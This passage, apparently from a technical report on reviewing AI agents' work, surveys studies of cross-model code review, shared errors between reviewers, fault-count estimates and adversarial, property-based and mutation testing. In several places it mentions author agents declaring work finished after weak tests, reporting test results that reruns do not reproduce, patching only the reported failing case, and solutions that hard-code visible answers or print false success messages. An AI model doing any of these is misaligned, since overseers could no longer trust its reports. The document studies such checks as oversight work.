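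*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test where a second model audited a judge's verdicts. Using an auditor from a different model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the judge. A Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The auditor helped most when its errors differed most from the judge's. The arrangement with the most similar errors gained 3 points and the one with the least similar errors gained 10, but the test covered only six arrangements.

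People seem to share fewer errors with each other than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

A result from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, seems to point the other way. They collected questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. A Llama model repeated the error just as consistently on only 9.6% of them. This criterion is strict, because it excludes questions that the Llama model got wrong less consistently. The Llama model was also five times as large, so it could probably answer many of the questions correctly. Still, the result suggests that asking a larger, different model can often expose consistent errors that asking one model repeatedly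 can't.

None of these studies measured missed faults in code. They used short questions with fixed answers, mostly without tools, whereas a reviewer that runs a program can learn that its first opinion was wrong.

### Why a model accepts its own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is especially likely to approve its own mistakes. Six models answered questions about medical images from five collections. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, always in a fresh context and without being told which model had given the answer. On average, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

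Jin and colleagues found that all six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its mistakes were. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that would accept another model's error half the time would accept its own between 70% and 90% of the time.

Self-attribution bias, the tendency to overrate work from the same conversation, can't explain this, because the model no longer had the conversation. A simpler explanation is that the model interprets the image the same way both times. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79% of the cases. If this carries over to code, having a reviewer work out its own answer before reading the author agent's protects less against errors when both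 use the same model.

A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would decide between two competing answers, then had a fresh session look only for that detail. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to code review, because the models were small (around 4 to 8 billion parameters) and reading a medical image differs a good deal from reviewing code.

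In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of tasks, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. One model solved a problem, and a second judged the solution correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues define the verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. This is how much accuracy improves if the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts a solution.

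The gain was usually smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when it judged those of a model from another family. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions resembled their own, even if the two models came from different families. Self-review may add little partly because recent models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

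These comparisons partly confound the difference between models with their strength. A strong model makes few errors, so judging its own work can improve the results only a little, while the other models it judges are weaker on average and have more room for improvement. The errors a strong model does make are also difficult ones, which any verifier might accept. The results for similar solutions are more direct evidence that difference matters, though models of equal strength may also write similar solutions.

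Gains were also larger in logic and mathematics, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, than on factual questions, where the verifier has to know the same thing as the solver. Code is probably more like logic and mathematics when the reviewer can run it, and more like factual questions when finding the fault requires knowing how an outside service behaves.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

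In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, in every pairing of writer and reviewer. Each agent wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code, and it then wrote the final program. The researchers used hidden tests to score the programs before and after review.

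| Draft by | Reviewed by | Passed before | Passed after | Fixed | Broken | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | 0.022 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 1.000 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | 0.046 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the review had no real effect. Xiang and colleagues corrected it because they made many comparisons, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. Both reviews of Codex's drafts significantly improved them, while Codex's review made Claude's drafts significantly worse. Claude's drafts did significantly better with Claude as the reviewer than with Codex (p = 0.032). The difference between the two mixed pairs was not significant (p = 0.144).

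The most relevant comparison for the advice to use another company's model is between the two reviewers of Codex's drafts. After Claude's review 104 programs passed, compared with 98 after Codex's own, though Xiang and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this difference. The advice failed when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts. Codex fixed 3 of the 10 wrong drafts, the same number as Claude did when reviewing its own work, but broke four times as many correct ones as Claude.

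The difference in the models' strength explains most of this pattern. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems, and its reviews raised Codex's drafts to roughly that level. Having Claude write the program itself cost $0.23 per task, about half the $0.44 total when it reviewed Codex's draft instead. These results don't suggest that the two models together could do anything Claude couldn't do alone.

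The design also made regressions likely. The reviewer had to return a complete program, and its instructions did not include a separate step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. A read-only reviewer would have had to describe a fault first, and the author agent could have rejected the finding. The 13 regressions occurred when a weaker reviewer had the final word, so they probably overstate the harm the same reviewer would do with read-only access.

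Some of the benefit may also have little to do with finding bugs. In one fix, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the scoring program from reading the solution.

### Separating the session, the model and its strength

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had three other models review the work in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. Each reviewer started in a fresh session. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of findings that match a planted error.

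| Reviewer | Work only | Work and original request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author's model) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

These scores give rough estimates of three effects. A fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than a self-check. With the work-only prompt, switching from the author's model to another changed the score by between −1.6 and +3.5 points. The gap between the strongest and weakest of the other models was 5.1 points with the work alone and 8.3 with the original request. Model strength appears to matter most, but none of these differences is statistically reliable after correction. Strength here is based on how developers position their own models, and GPT-5.4 belongs to a later generation than the two Gemini models.

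The advantage of a different model is clearer when both it and the author's model review the work. In the first run, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found significantly fewer: 64, or 42.7%. On the 29 pieces of work where the mixed pair could be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the mixed pair's success therefore comes simply from having GPT-5.4 in it.

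The two reviewers in the mixed pair still tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85 errors, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses, calculated from the counts, was 0.31.

The best choice of reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On code, the author's own model in a fresh session scored highest, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, every reviewer from another developer beat every arrangement with the author's model. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they suggest that results from code may not apply to documents, or the reverse.

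A different model also introduces errors from its own training. Song classed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms as errors of this kind. Most wrongly claimed that some feature or tool did not exist, an error one would expect when the reviewer's training data predate the software.

The doubts about Song's records of the Claude reviews apply here too, because these comparisons reuse the same reviews and nobody kept the original output. The reviews by the other models have better records, but Song left out 14 of those sessions, which had failed. GPT-5.4 ran in an agent that could read files, and Song doesn't know which folder it ran in, so it could conceivably have had access to the list of planted errors, though none of its findings mentions such a file.

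The scoring may have favoured the other models too. The answer key was in Korean, but two thirds of the fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so automatic keyword matching may have missed correct findings. The Claude reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in the three runs. Over all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7%. These ranges don't overlap, which is some evidence that the gap isn't just variation between runs, but they come from the same few sessions.

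### When another company's model is worth using

A team that can use only one reviewer should prioritize the reviewer's strength over its model family. Tan and colleagues compared the two factors in a small but unusually clean study. They trained classifiers to detect a Qwen model's consistent errors from the internal activity of that model and of a second model, the verifier. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a right answer and a wrong one in the correct order.

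| Verifier | About 3 billion parameters | About 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same family (Qwen) | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Different family (Llama) | 0.845 | 0.879 |

Using the larger verifier added about 3.3 points in either family, and using the different family added about 1 point at either size. This method reads a model's internal state, which a team can't do with most commercial reviewers, and the models are old. But the relative sizes of the two gains agree with what Xiang and colleagues and Song found. Another company's model is a good choice for a sole reviewer if it is at least about as strong as the author agent's model. A clearly weaker model is likely to miss more problems and, if it can rewrite the work, to introduce more.

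A second reviewer is a different matter, because it has to find what the first one missed. If two reviewers miss different shares, m₁ and m₂, both miss

m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of faults. If the team runs the same model again, and it also misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two runs' misses, 35.2% of faults get past both. If the team instead adds a weaker model that misses 60%, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first reviewer's, 31.2% get past both. The weaker model adds more than a second run of the stronger one, even though it would be a poor choice on its own. These correlations are invented, and the comparison leaves out false alarms, which a weaker reviewer may raise more often.

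Knowing which company made each model is a poor guide to ρ. A team that has already planted faults to measure its reviewers can calculate ρ directly from the lists of faults each reviewer missed. This takes no extra reviews, and the result reflects the team's own kind of work. It may change whenever a developer updates a model.

Without such a measurement, a reasonable default is the strongest available model as the first reviewer and a comparably strong model from another developer as the second. Adding the second reviewer means sending the code to one more company and probably dealing with some false alarms about unfamiliar tools. That seems worth it when the code might leak customer data.

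### Votes and lists of findings

Some teams use a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones and five of them worth 1.96. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong about one time in eleven.

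This test counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But other tasks give similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

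Voting works less well when some of the models are near-copies of each other. Five of Bugaud's 17 models were variants of Qwen2.5. On 2.5% of the questions in his main test, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Giving each model family a single vote recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on those questions.

For 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. In code review, the team can test a finding instead of voting on it. If one reviewer out of nine reports that two tenants with the same user number receive each other's data, the team can run that case and see whether it happens. Because a vote would discard a rare finding like this, reviewers should submit separate lists, and the author agent should check each finding on its evidence, however many reviewers raised it.

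Even with this arrangement, adding reviewers has diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was only about 3 points higher with four reviewers running on the same model than with one.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two separate lists of findings also give an estimate of how many faults remain, without any planted ones. Suppose the first reviewer of a change finds 12 real faults and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that it detects about half of all faults. Its 10 faults are then about half of the total, so the total is about 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves 4 that neither saw. In general,

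estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

With such small numbers, the estimate changes a lot with the number of faults both reviewers found. If they had 5 faults in common, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had 7, it would be about 17. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded findings describe the same fault. False alarms must be removed from both lists first, because any that only one reviewer raised would increase the estimated total.

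The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the overlap between their findings is too large and the estimate is too low, sometimes drastically. For example, if there are 100 faults and two reviewers each find 60, with the correlation of 0.5 from the start of this section, both miss 28. Together they find 72, with 48 in common, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. The team would conclude that about 3 faults remain, when 28 do.

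Song's planted errors allow a check against a known total. Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 102. The true total was 150. The estimate implies that 17 errors were missed by both models, but the actual number was 65, even though the models came from different companies.

Dividing the work between the reviewers can cause the opposite error. If one looks only for security problems and the other only for wrong calculations, they will have few findings in common, and the estimated total will be far too high. The method needs both reviewers to examine everything.

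When reviewers have the same instructions, the estimate of remaining faults is best read as a minimum. If it is 4, the work needs another look, but if it is zero, the reviewers may be missing the same faults. A team with planted faults can run the calculation on those first to see how far the estimate falls short for its own pair of reviewers.

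## Adversarial tests as evidence

When only one of several reviewers reports a fault, counting opinions can't show whether the fault is real, but a test often can. The author agent can run the test and see the same failure, and so can a third party who knows nothing about either agent. Without a test, they would have to trust the reviewer's reading of the code.

When a test fails, someone still has to check whether the program really produces the reported output and whether that output is wrong. Anyone can check the first by running the program. The second takes judgment, but only about a single input.

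A model can often turn a known fault into a failing test. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a language model received the description of each bug and the patch that fixed it, and its tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs. The projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favors the model, because developers had written those tests without the particular bug in mind. The model's task resembles that of a reviewer that has just located a fault, although a reviewer has no patch. Even with the patch, the model's tests missed 9 bugs, so a team that ignores every finding without a failing test will probably dismiss some correct ones.

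### From a requirement to a failing case

Here is an invented illustration. A shop's program keeps prices in a cache, because each customer may pay a different price for each item. The author agent builds the key by joining the customer's name and the item's name. It tests customers "a" and "b" with item "x", gets the keys "ax" and "bx", sees both prices come back correctly, and reports that it has finished. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

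1. It derives a requirement from the task. Prices depend on both the customer and the item, so two different pairs must never share a key.
2. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement. Joining the names loses the boundary between them, so customer "a" with item "bc" and customer "ab" with item "c" both get the key "abc".
3. It runs the case on a disposable copy. It stores a price of 5 for the first pair and asks for the price of the second, which nobody has stored. The program returns 5.
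4. It confirms that the expected answer is right. The cache should report that it has no price for the second pair. The reviewer checks that the shop allows names of different lengths, since names of equal length can't collide this way, and that nothing in the task lets these customers share prices.
5. It reports the smallest failing case, with the requirement, the command, the expected result and the actual one.

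The reviewer may first have found the fault with customer "north" and item "westlamp", which collide with "northwest" and "lamp". The three-letter version makes the cause easier to see, and no shorter one exists unless a name can be empty.

The requirement belongs in the report because an author agent can repair the reported case and leave the fault in place. Suppose it puts a hyphen between the names:

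| Customer | Item | Names joined directly | Names joined with a hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | bc | abc | a-bc |
| ab | c | abc | ab-c |
| a-b | c | a-bc | a-b-c |
| a | b-c | ab-c | a-b-c |

The reviewer's test now passes, but the fault remains for any shop with hyphens in its names. Storing the two names as separate parts of the key fixes it.

### Tests written without sight of the code

Software testers call the source of a test's expected answers the oracle. A reviewer that reads the code first may use the code as its oracle. For example, after reading how the program joins the names, the reviewer could easily write a test that expects the key "abc".

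One remedy is to have an agent write the tests before it has seen the program. AgentCoder, a research system from 2023, already divided the work this way. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written in a fresh context caught more faults than tests written in the session that had the faulty code. They also tried to improve the tests that models wrote with the code in view by having the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question their own tests afterwards. With all three methods, the tests still caught 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the task description alone.

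Models that can see the code seem to rely mostly on it. Adding the task description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average. Konstantinou and colleagues tested deliberately vague descriptions on one benchmark, and detection was about 11 to 14 points higher with a vague description alone than with the full description and the code. Even a reviewer with a poorly written task should therefore draft its first tests before it opens the diff.

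Even when the code is hidden, the tester may not know the right answers. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) hid the code from every tester and varied what else the tester knew. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 small Python programs from short descriptions, called tickets, which left out some special cases. Thirty of the programs were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for all 48, the harness ran the tests, and Sonnet 4.6 tried to repair any program that failed one. A program counted as correct if it passed a separate set of hidden tests.

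| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 38% |
| Ticket | 0 | 38% |
| Ticket, and a request for twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| Ticket, and a request to list the behaviours first | 2 | – |
| Ticket, and a request to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 60% |
| Ticket and specification, as a paragraph | 27 | – |
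| Ticket and specification, as a list of rules with one test for each | 30 | 100% |

The testers given only the ticket mostly tried ordinary inputs. Asking for edge cases helped, but only with the obvious ones. On a task about splitting results into pages, the tester that was asked for edge cases caught all six programs that accepted a page number below 1. On a task about limiting a number to a range, it caught only two of the six programs that accepted a lower limit above the upper one.

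Better tests also led to better repairs. The edge-case tests caught 18 faulty programs, but only 11 of them were repaired correctly, because the failing tests showed only part of what was wrong. When the tests were based on the list of rules, all 30 repairs succeeded. The hyphen in the price cache is another example of this kind of incomplete repair.

Part of these gains came from extra information, because the models that wrote the programs saw only the ticket, while the best tester also had the rules. With the same rules, those models would presumably have made fewer of these mistakes. When Haeri and Ghelichi had a model derive the rules from the ticket, its tests recovered only part of the benefit, because the derived rules restated the ordinary behaviour and missed the cases the ticket left unstated. A reviewer therefore needs the sources behind a task, such as earlier requests and documentation.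 The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study accepted a lot of wrong code, often without having the earlier request that it violated.

The programs were also small, and most of their faults were missing checks on unusual inputs. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts, so the experiment can't show whether a specification helps find faulty algorithms. The advantage over edge-case tests also appeared with other companies' models, at 28 percentage points in final correctness with GPT-5.3-codex and 19 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

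There is also some evidence from production. In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe how their company, HireNimbus, builds software for small service firms. One agent writes the code from a detailed specification, and another writes adversarial tests from the same specification without seeing the code. In three to four weeks, the company built 17 features with 18 sets of these tests, and the whole process caught five bugs or gaps before the code was merged, including a missing field in a notification. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear whether ordinary tests would have caught the same five.

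### Property-based testing

An ordinary test tries one input. In property-based testing, the reviewer writes a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program checks it on many random ones. For the price cache, the rule is that different pairs get different keys. Common tools, such as Hypothesis for Python, also shrink a failing input automatically, which saves the reviewer part of the last step.

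Short, unrealistic names are far better at finding this fault than realistic ones. A generator that produces only ten-letter names will never find the collision, because names of equal length can't collide. If it instead chooses among the six possible names of one or two letters that contain only "a" and "b", two random pairs collide about once in 81 tries, so a thousand tries would expose the fault about a dozen times.

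Haeri and Ghelichi also evaluated property-based tests. The tester received only the ticket and wrote general rules, such as that a result is always sorted. Its tests caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs, compared with 18 for the edge-case tests. This somewhat weakens their conclusion that the content of the specification matters most, since a tester without the specification came close to one that had it. Property-based tests look like the best option in the study for a reviewer with only a short task description.

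Two of the method's 15 sets of properties raised false alarms by rejecting a correct program. Both required a function that reads Roman numerals to reject "IIII", although the specification ruled out only invalid characters. Many people would also consider "IIII" a mistake, so a reviewer can't rely on general knowledge to recognize the false alarm and has to check the specification.

### Mutation testing

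Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. It plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and counts how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, make at least one test fail. The same technique can also measure how well a reviewer detects faults.

Suppose the price cache now stores the names as separate parts of the key and has two tests: the author agent's test and the reviewer's collision test. Three mutants show what each test can detect:

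| Planted fault | Author's test: "a" and "b" with "x" | Reviewer's test: "a" with "bc", "ab" with "c" |
|---|---|---|
| The key leaves out the customer | Fails, as it should | Passes |
| The key leaves out the item | Passes | Passes |
| The key joins the names directly | Passes | Fails, as it should |

Neither test fails when the item is missing from the key. A third test, with one customer and two items, would catch this error, but neither agent had come up with it.

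*GameLogicBench* shows how often real tests have such gaps. Its builders made 666 mutants for 36 tasks, each mutant lacking one capability that its task requires. The original checks accepted 127 of them (19%), which led the builders to find 24 missing checks across 19 tasks. The original checks had accepted the correct solutions, so testing the checks only on correct programs would have revealed none of these gaps.

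In a comparison of nine models, adding the missing checks changed only three verdicts on real submissions from pass to fail. So the gaps, though common, rarely affected agents' actual results. Mutants show which faults the tests can detect, but agents may rarely make those faults.

In this benchmark, trying varied inputs mattered more than checking what happened along the way. When the builders applied the full checks only to the one scenario that the agents could see while working, 76% of the mutants passed, as did 418 of 488 real submissions that had failed the full evaluation. When they used every scenario but checked only how each game ended, 35% of the mutants and 64 of the 488 submissions passed. Varied inputs probably matter more for many other programs too, including a cache that works for the one pair of customers in its author's test.

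Some mutants should survive. For example, if the program stores the item's name before the customer's, every lookup still works, so no test should fail. *GameLogicBench* therefore examines each surviving mutant, adds a check if it reveals a real gap, and otherwise records why the task allows that behaviour. It also includes a second correct solution for each task, written differently from the first, which the checks must accept. This guards against tests that reject a program merely for working in an unexpected way.

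### Repeating results and testing the checker

A reviewer can also test the results an author agent reports, such as "42 tests passed" or "lookups are 30% faster", by running the same command on the recorded copy and comparing the output. If only 40 tests pass and two don't run, the report was wrong or came from an earlier version. Timings vary between runs, so the reviewer should decide beforehand how large a difference matters and repeat the measurement several times.

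The review agent in *GameLogicBench* reruns every reported result. Because rerunning the author agent's command can't reveal a mistake in the command itself, the review agent also recomputes the important quantities instead of reading the values that the task's program prints. It receives the acceptance standard but not the builders' notes, and it confirms that three runs of the same solution give identical results. No controlled comparison shows how much these checks help.

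The reviewer's own test may also be faulty. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed reliable automatic checks for 29 tasks, because its results depended on which attempts counted as successes. Before using a check, the researchers confirmed that it accepted correct solutions and rejected known wrong ones, including programs that always gave the same answer, stored the answers to the visible examples, or printed a false message of success. For repairs to a software library, the check had to accept the original library and reject the version with a planted defect.

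A reviewer can do the same with the collision test. The test should fail on the program that joins the names and pass on a corrected version, which the reviewer can write in its disposable copy. If the test contains a misspelled function name, it fails on both versions, so the failure is not evidence of the collision.

The reviewer should also try a cache that never stores anything. The test looks up a price that nobody stored, so this cache gives the expected response and passes. It would fail if the test also looked up the first pair's price.

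### Wrong expectations and flawed specifications

Even a test that works as intended may check for the wrong answer. Haeri and Ghelichi measured this on three tasks with unusual rules. The edge-case tester, which had only the ticket, expected a wrong answer in 3 of 36 cases, and its tests rejected correct code in a third of the checks. The tester with the specification made no such errors. When Haeri and Ghelichi used Python's standard library to define the correct answers, tests written from the ticket alone rejected correct code 68% of the time.

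More testers would not necessarily have helped. One of the three tasks was a function that converts a positive number into a spreadsheet column name. All three independently written sets of edge-case tests required an error for 0, but the correct program returned an empty string. The specification didn't cover 0, so there was no expected answer to test against. A reviewer should report such a case as a question about the task.

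A tester's wrong expectation can also spoil the repair of a real fault. On six further tasks, the edge-case tester and the tester with the specification each caught 40 of 42 faulty programs. After repair, 78% of the programs were correct with the edge-case tester and 96% with the tester that had the specification. Almost all of the difference came from a function that formats durations. The edge-case tester expected "1h 0m 0s" where the specification required "1h", and the repairs used the tester's format.

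*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that tests detect faults better when their expected answers come from a written specification, but that a person still has to check those answers.

A specification doesn't help when it is wrong, either. Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately damaged theirs. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs, though the remaining tests were all accurate. When they instead added wrong rules under which the faults counted as correct, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rules remained, but 15 of 87 tests expected wrong answers. They conclude that neither kind of damage goes unnoticed. This seems too optimistic about missing rules, since a team that doesn't know a rule is missing sees only that all its tests pass.

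At HireNimbus, the contract for a payment feature specified that the amount due comes from the total on the quote. The program passed the adversarial tests after two attempts. Two faults appeared later. Final invoices ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the online payment service, and discounts were not applied correctly to the final amount. The contract mentioned neither these deposits nor discounts, so the author agent hadn't written code to handle them and the testing agent hadn't tested for them.

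Sengupta and colleagues sort each failed test into one of four classes before anyone changes the code:

| Class | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The code breaks a clear rule | Repair the code and keep the test |
| Gap | The contract leaves out necessary behaviour | Complete the contract and try again |
| Noise | The failure comes from the environment or is irrelevant | Correct the test setup |
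| Ambiguity | The contract allows several valid behaviours | Clarify the contract and rebuild |

This can prevent an author agent from repairing code to satisfy a bad test. It could not have caught the payment faults, because no test failed. Checking the code against old invoices that the firm knew to be right might have exposed them, since an invoice with a cash deposit reflects the missing rule even if nobody wrote it into the contract. A reviewer that looks for an oracle outside the specification has some protection against errors in the specification.

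### Qualities without a test, and work other than code

Some objections can't become tests. *GameLogicBench* accepted a game rule only if its correctness could be expressed as a single right value, a permitted order of events, or a quantity that must stay constant. It rejected anything that depended on how a game looked or felt to play. A reviewer can apply the same criterion to findings, which would admit "these two pairs share a key" but not "this design will be hard to change." The second finding may still be more important. If so, the reviewer should report it as a judgment, with reasons, rather than invent a measurement to make it look like a test result.

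For work other than code, the equivalent of a failing test is a specific discrepancy that someone else can look up or recompute.

| Claim in the work | How a reviewer tries to break it | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source supports a statement | Opens the source and compares the number, date, group and conditions | The passage, its location and the difference |
| A table's totals or averages are right | Recomputes them from the original data by another method | The data, the calculation and both results |
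| Something holds in every case | Searches the records for an exception | The exception |

Recomputing a table by a different method can expose a mistake that the original method would repeat. Abkin and colleagues had agents use SQL, the usual database query language, to answer questions about a sales database, then compared the answers with a reference calculated without SQL. In another group of tasks, agents wrote queries to clean up records, and each query had to give correct results on the database they could see and on five others.

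Suppose an agent reports that a firm's sales grew by 15% on average, because they grew by 10% in one region and 20% in another. The reviewer reruns the agent's spreadsheet and gets 15%. It then adds up the original sales figures and finds that the first region started with 90% of sales, so total sales grew by 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. The reviewer also needs to check the expected answer of 11%, because 15% is correct if the client wanted the average of the two regions' growth rates.

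Checking a citation takes more judgment. A reviewer can show that a source gives 12% where the report gives 21%, and anyone can confirm it. It is harder to settle whether a cautious sentence in the source supports a confident one in the report, and two agents with the same model may misread the source in the same way. The experiments described above used programs and database queries, so they don't show how well reviewers make this kind of judgment.

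### Whether running tests explains why some reviewers help

It would be convenient if the ability to run tests separated useful reviewers from useless ones. The evidence doesn't support such a simple rule.

Running tests isn't enough to catch faulty code. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the harness ran every tester's tests, but those written from the ticket alone caught none of the 30 faulty programs, and as many programs ended up wrong as with no tests. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could also write and run tests, yet even the best of them accepted most of the wrong code. Some reviewers may rarely write or run tests even when they can. Those in Yang and colleagues' study of known bugs mostly read and searched.

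Reviewers do not always need to run tests. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude could not run code when it reviewed Codex's drafts, yet many more programs were correct afterwards. However, Claude was the stronger programmer, and the tasks were self-contained contest problems, for which reading the code may be enough.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting a reviewer or tester run code. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer the ability to run code together with access to the whole project. Reviewers could run code in all four review designs that Zhang and colleagues compared. Haeri and Ghelichi varied what the tester knew, not whether it could run code.

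A direct experiment would have one model review the same mixture of right and wrong work under three conditions. The reviewer would only read the work in the first, also write tests but never see their results in the second, and both write and run tests in the third. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much the reviewer gains from having to name a concrete input and an expected answer, and comparing the last two would show how much it gains from seeing the results.

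The results suggest that detecting errors depends mainly on choosing the right input and knowing the right answer. Running the test can then remove false alarms, because the reviewer can drop a finding if the suspected failure doesn't occur. It also gives the author agent a concrete result to work from, which led to more repairs in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

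## Reviewing plans and proposed actions before they are carried out

A reviewer can't run adversarial tests on a plan because there is nothing to run yet. The errors to look for are also different. A plan may rest on a false assumption, miss a requirement, include work nobody asked for, put steps in the wrong order, or contain an irreversible step. Irreversible steps are the best reason to review before the work starts, because a later review can't restore deleted customer data. A mistake in the plan can also carry over into later work, as unnoticed mistakes in code did in the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied.

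### A plan for a database migration

A migration changes the structure of a database, usually one that already holds real data. Here is an invented example. A shop's customers log in with a user name, and the team wants them to log in with their email address instead. The author agent proposes four steps:

1. Convert every stored email address to lower case.
2. Add a rule to the database that no two accounts may have the same address.
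3. Delete the column that holds the user names.
4. Release the new login page.

The reviewer starts in a fresh context with read-only access to the code and the database, and could proceed as follows:

1. It lists the requirements from the task before it opens the plan.
2. It matches requirements to steps. A requirement without a step is missing from the plan, and a step without a requirement may be outside the scope.
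3. For each step, it writes down what must be true for the step to work. It checks what it can by reading or querying, and marks the rest as open.
4. It goes through the steps in order and works out what state the system would be in if the work stopped after each one.
5. It notes how to undo each step and what the team would need for that.
6. It reports its findings with the evidence. The harness saves the version that the team finally approves.

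In this plan, the second step assumes that every account has its own address. A query that only reads data can refute this:

`SELECT lower(email), count(*) FROM accounts WHERE email IS NOT NULL GROUP BY lower(email) HAVING count(*) > 1;`

It lists every address that would belong to more than one account after conversion to lower case. If it returned 212 addresses, the database would reject the new rule, and the migration would stop after the first step had already overwritten the original spellings. The author agent may have looked for duplicates and found none, because "Ann@example.com" and "ann@example.com" are different until the first step makes them the same.

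The other checks could produce these findings:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Some accounts have no email address, and no step gives their owners a way to log in |
| Scope | The team wanted a new login, not the deletion of user names, which another program still prints on invoices |
| Order | Between steps 3 and 4, the old login page needs a column that no longer exists, so nobody can log in |
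| Undoing a step | The team can remove the rule from step 2, but only a backup can restore the original spellings and the user names |

Even if the query had found no duplicates, a new customer could create one an hour later, so the author agent should run the query again just before adding the rule. The team can also rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. This would expose the duplicates, but probably not the problem with the invoices unless the rehearsal includes the program involved.

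### How well reviewers judge plans

There is much less evidence on reviewing plans than on reviewing finished code. The closest experiment used people as reviewers and compared checking the plan with checking each action as the agent carried it out. It had no condition in which people reviewed only the finished result.

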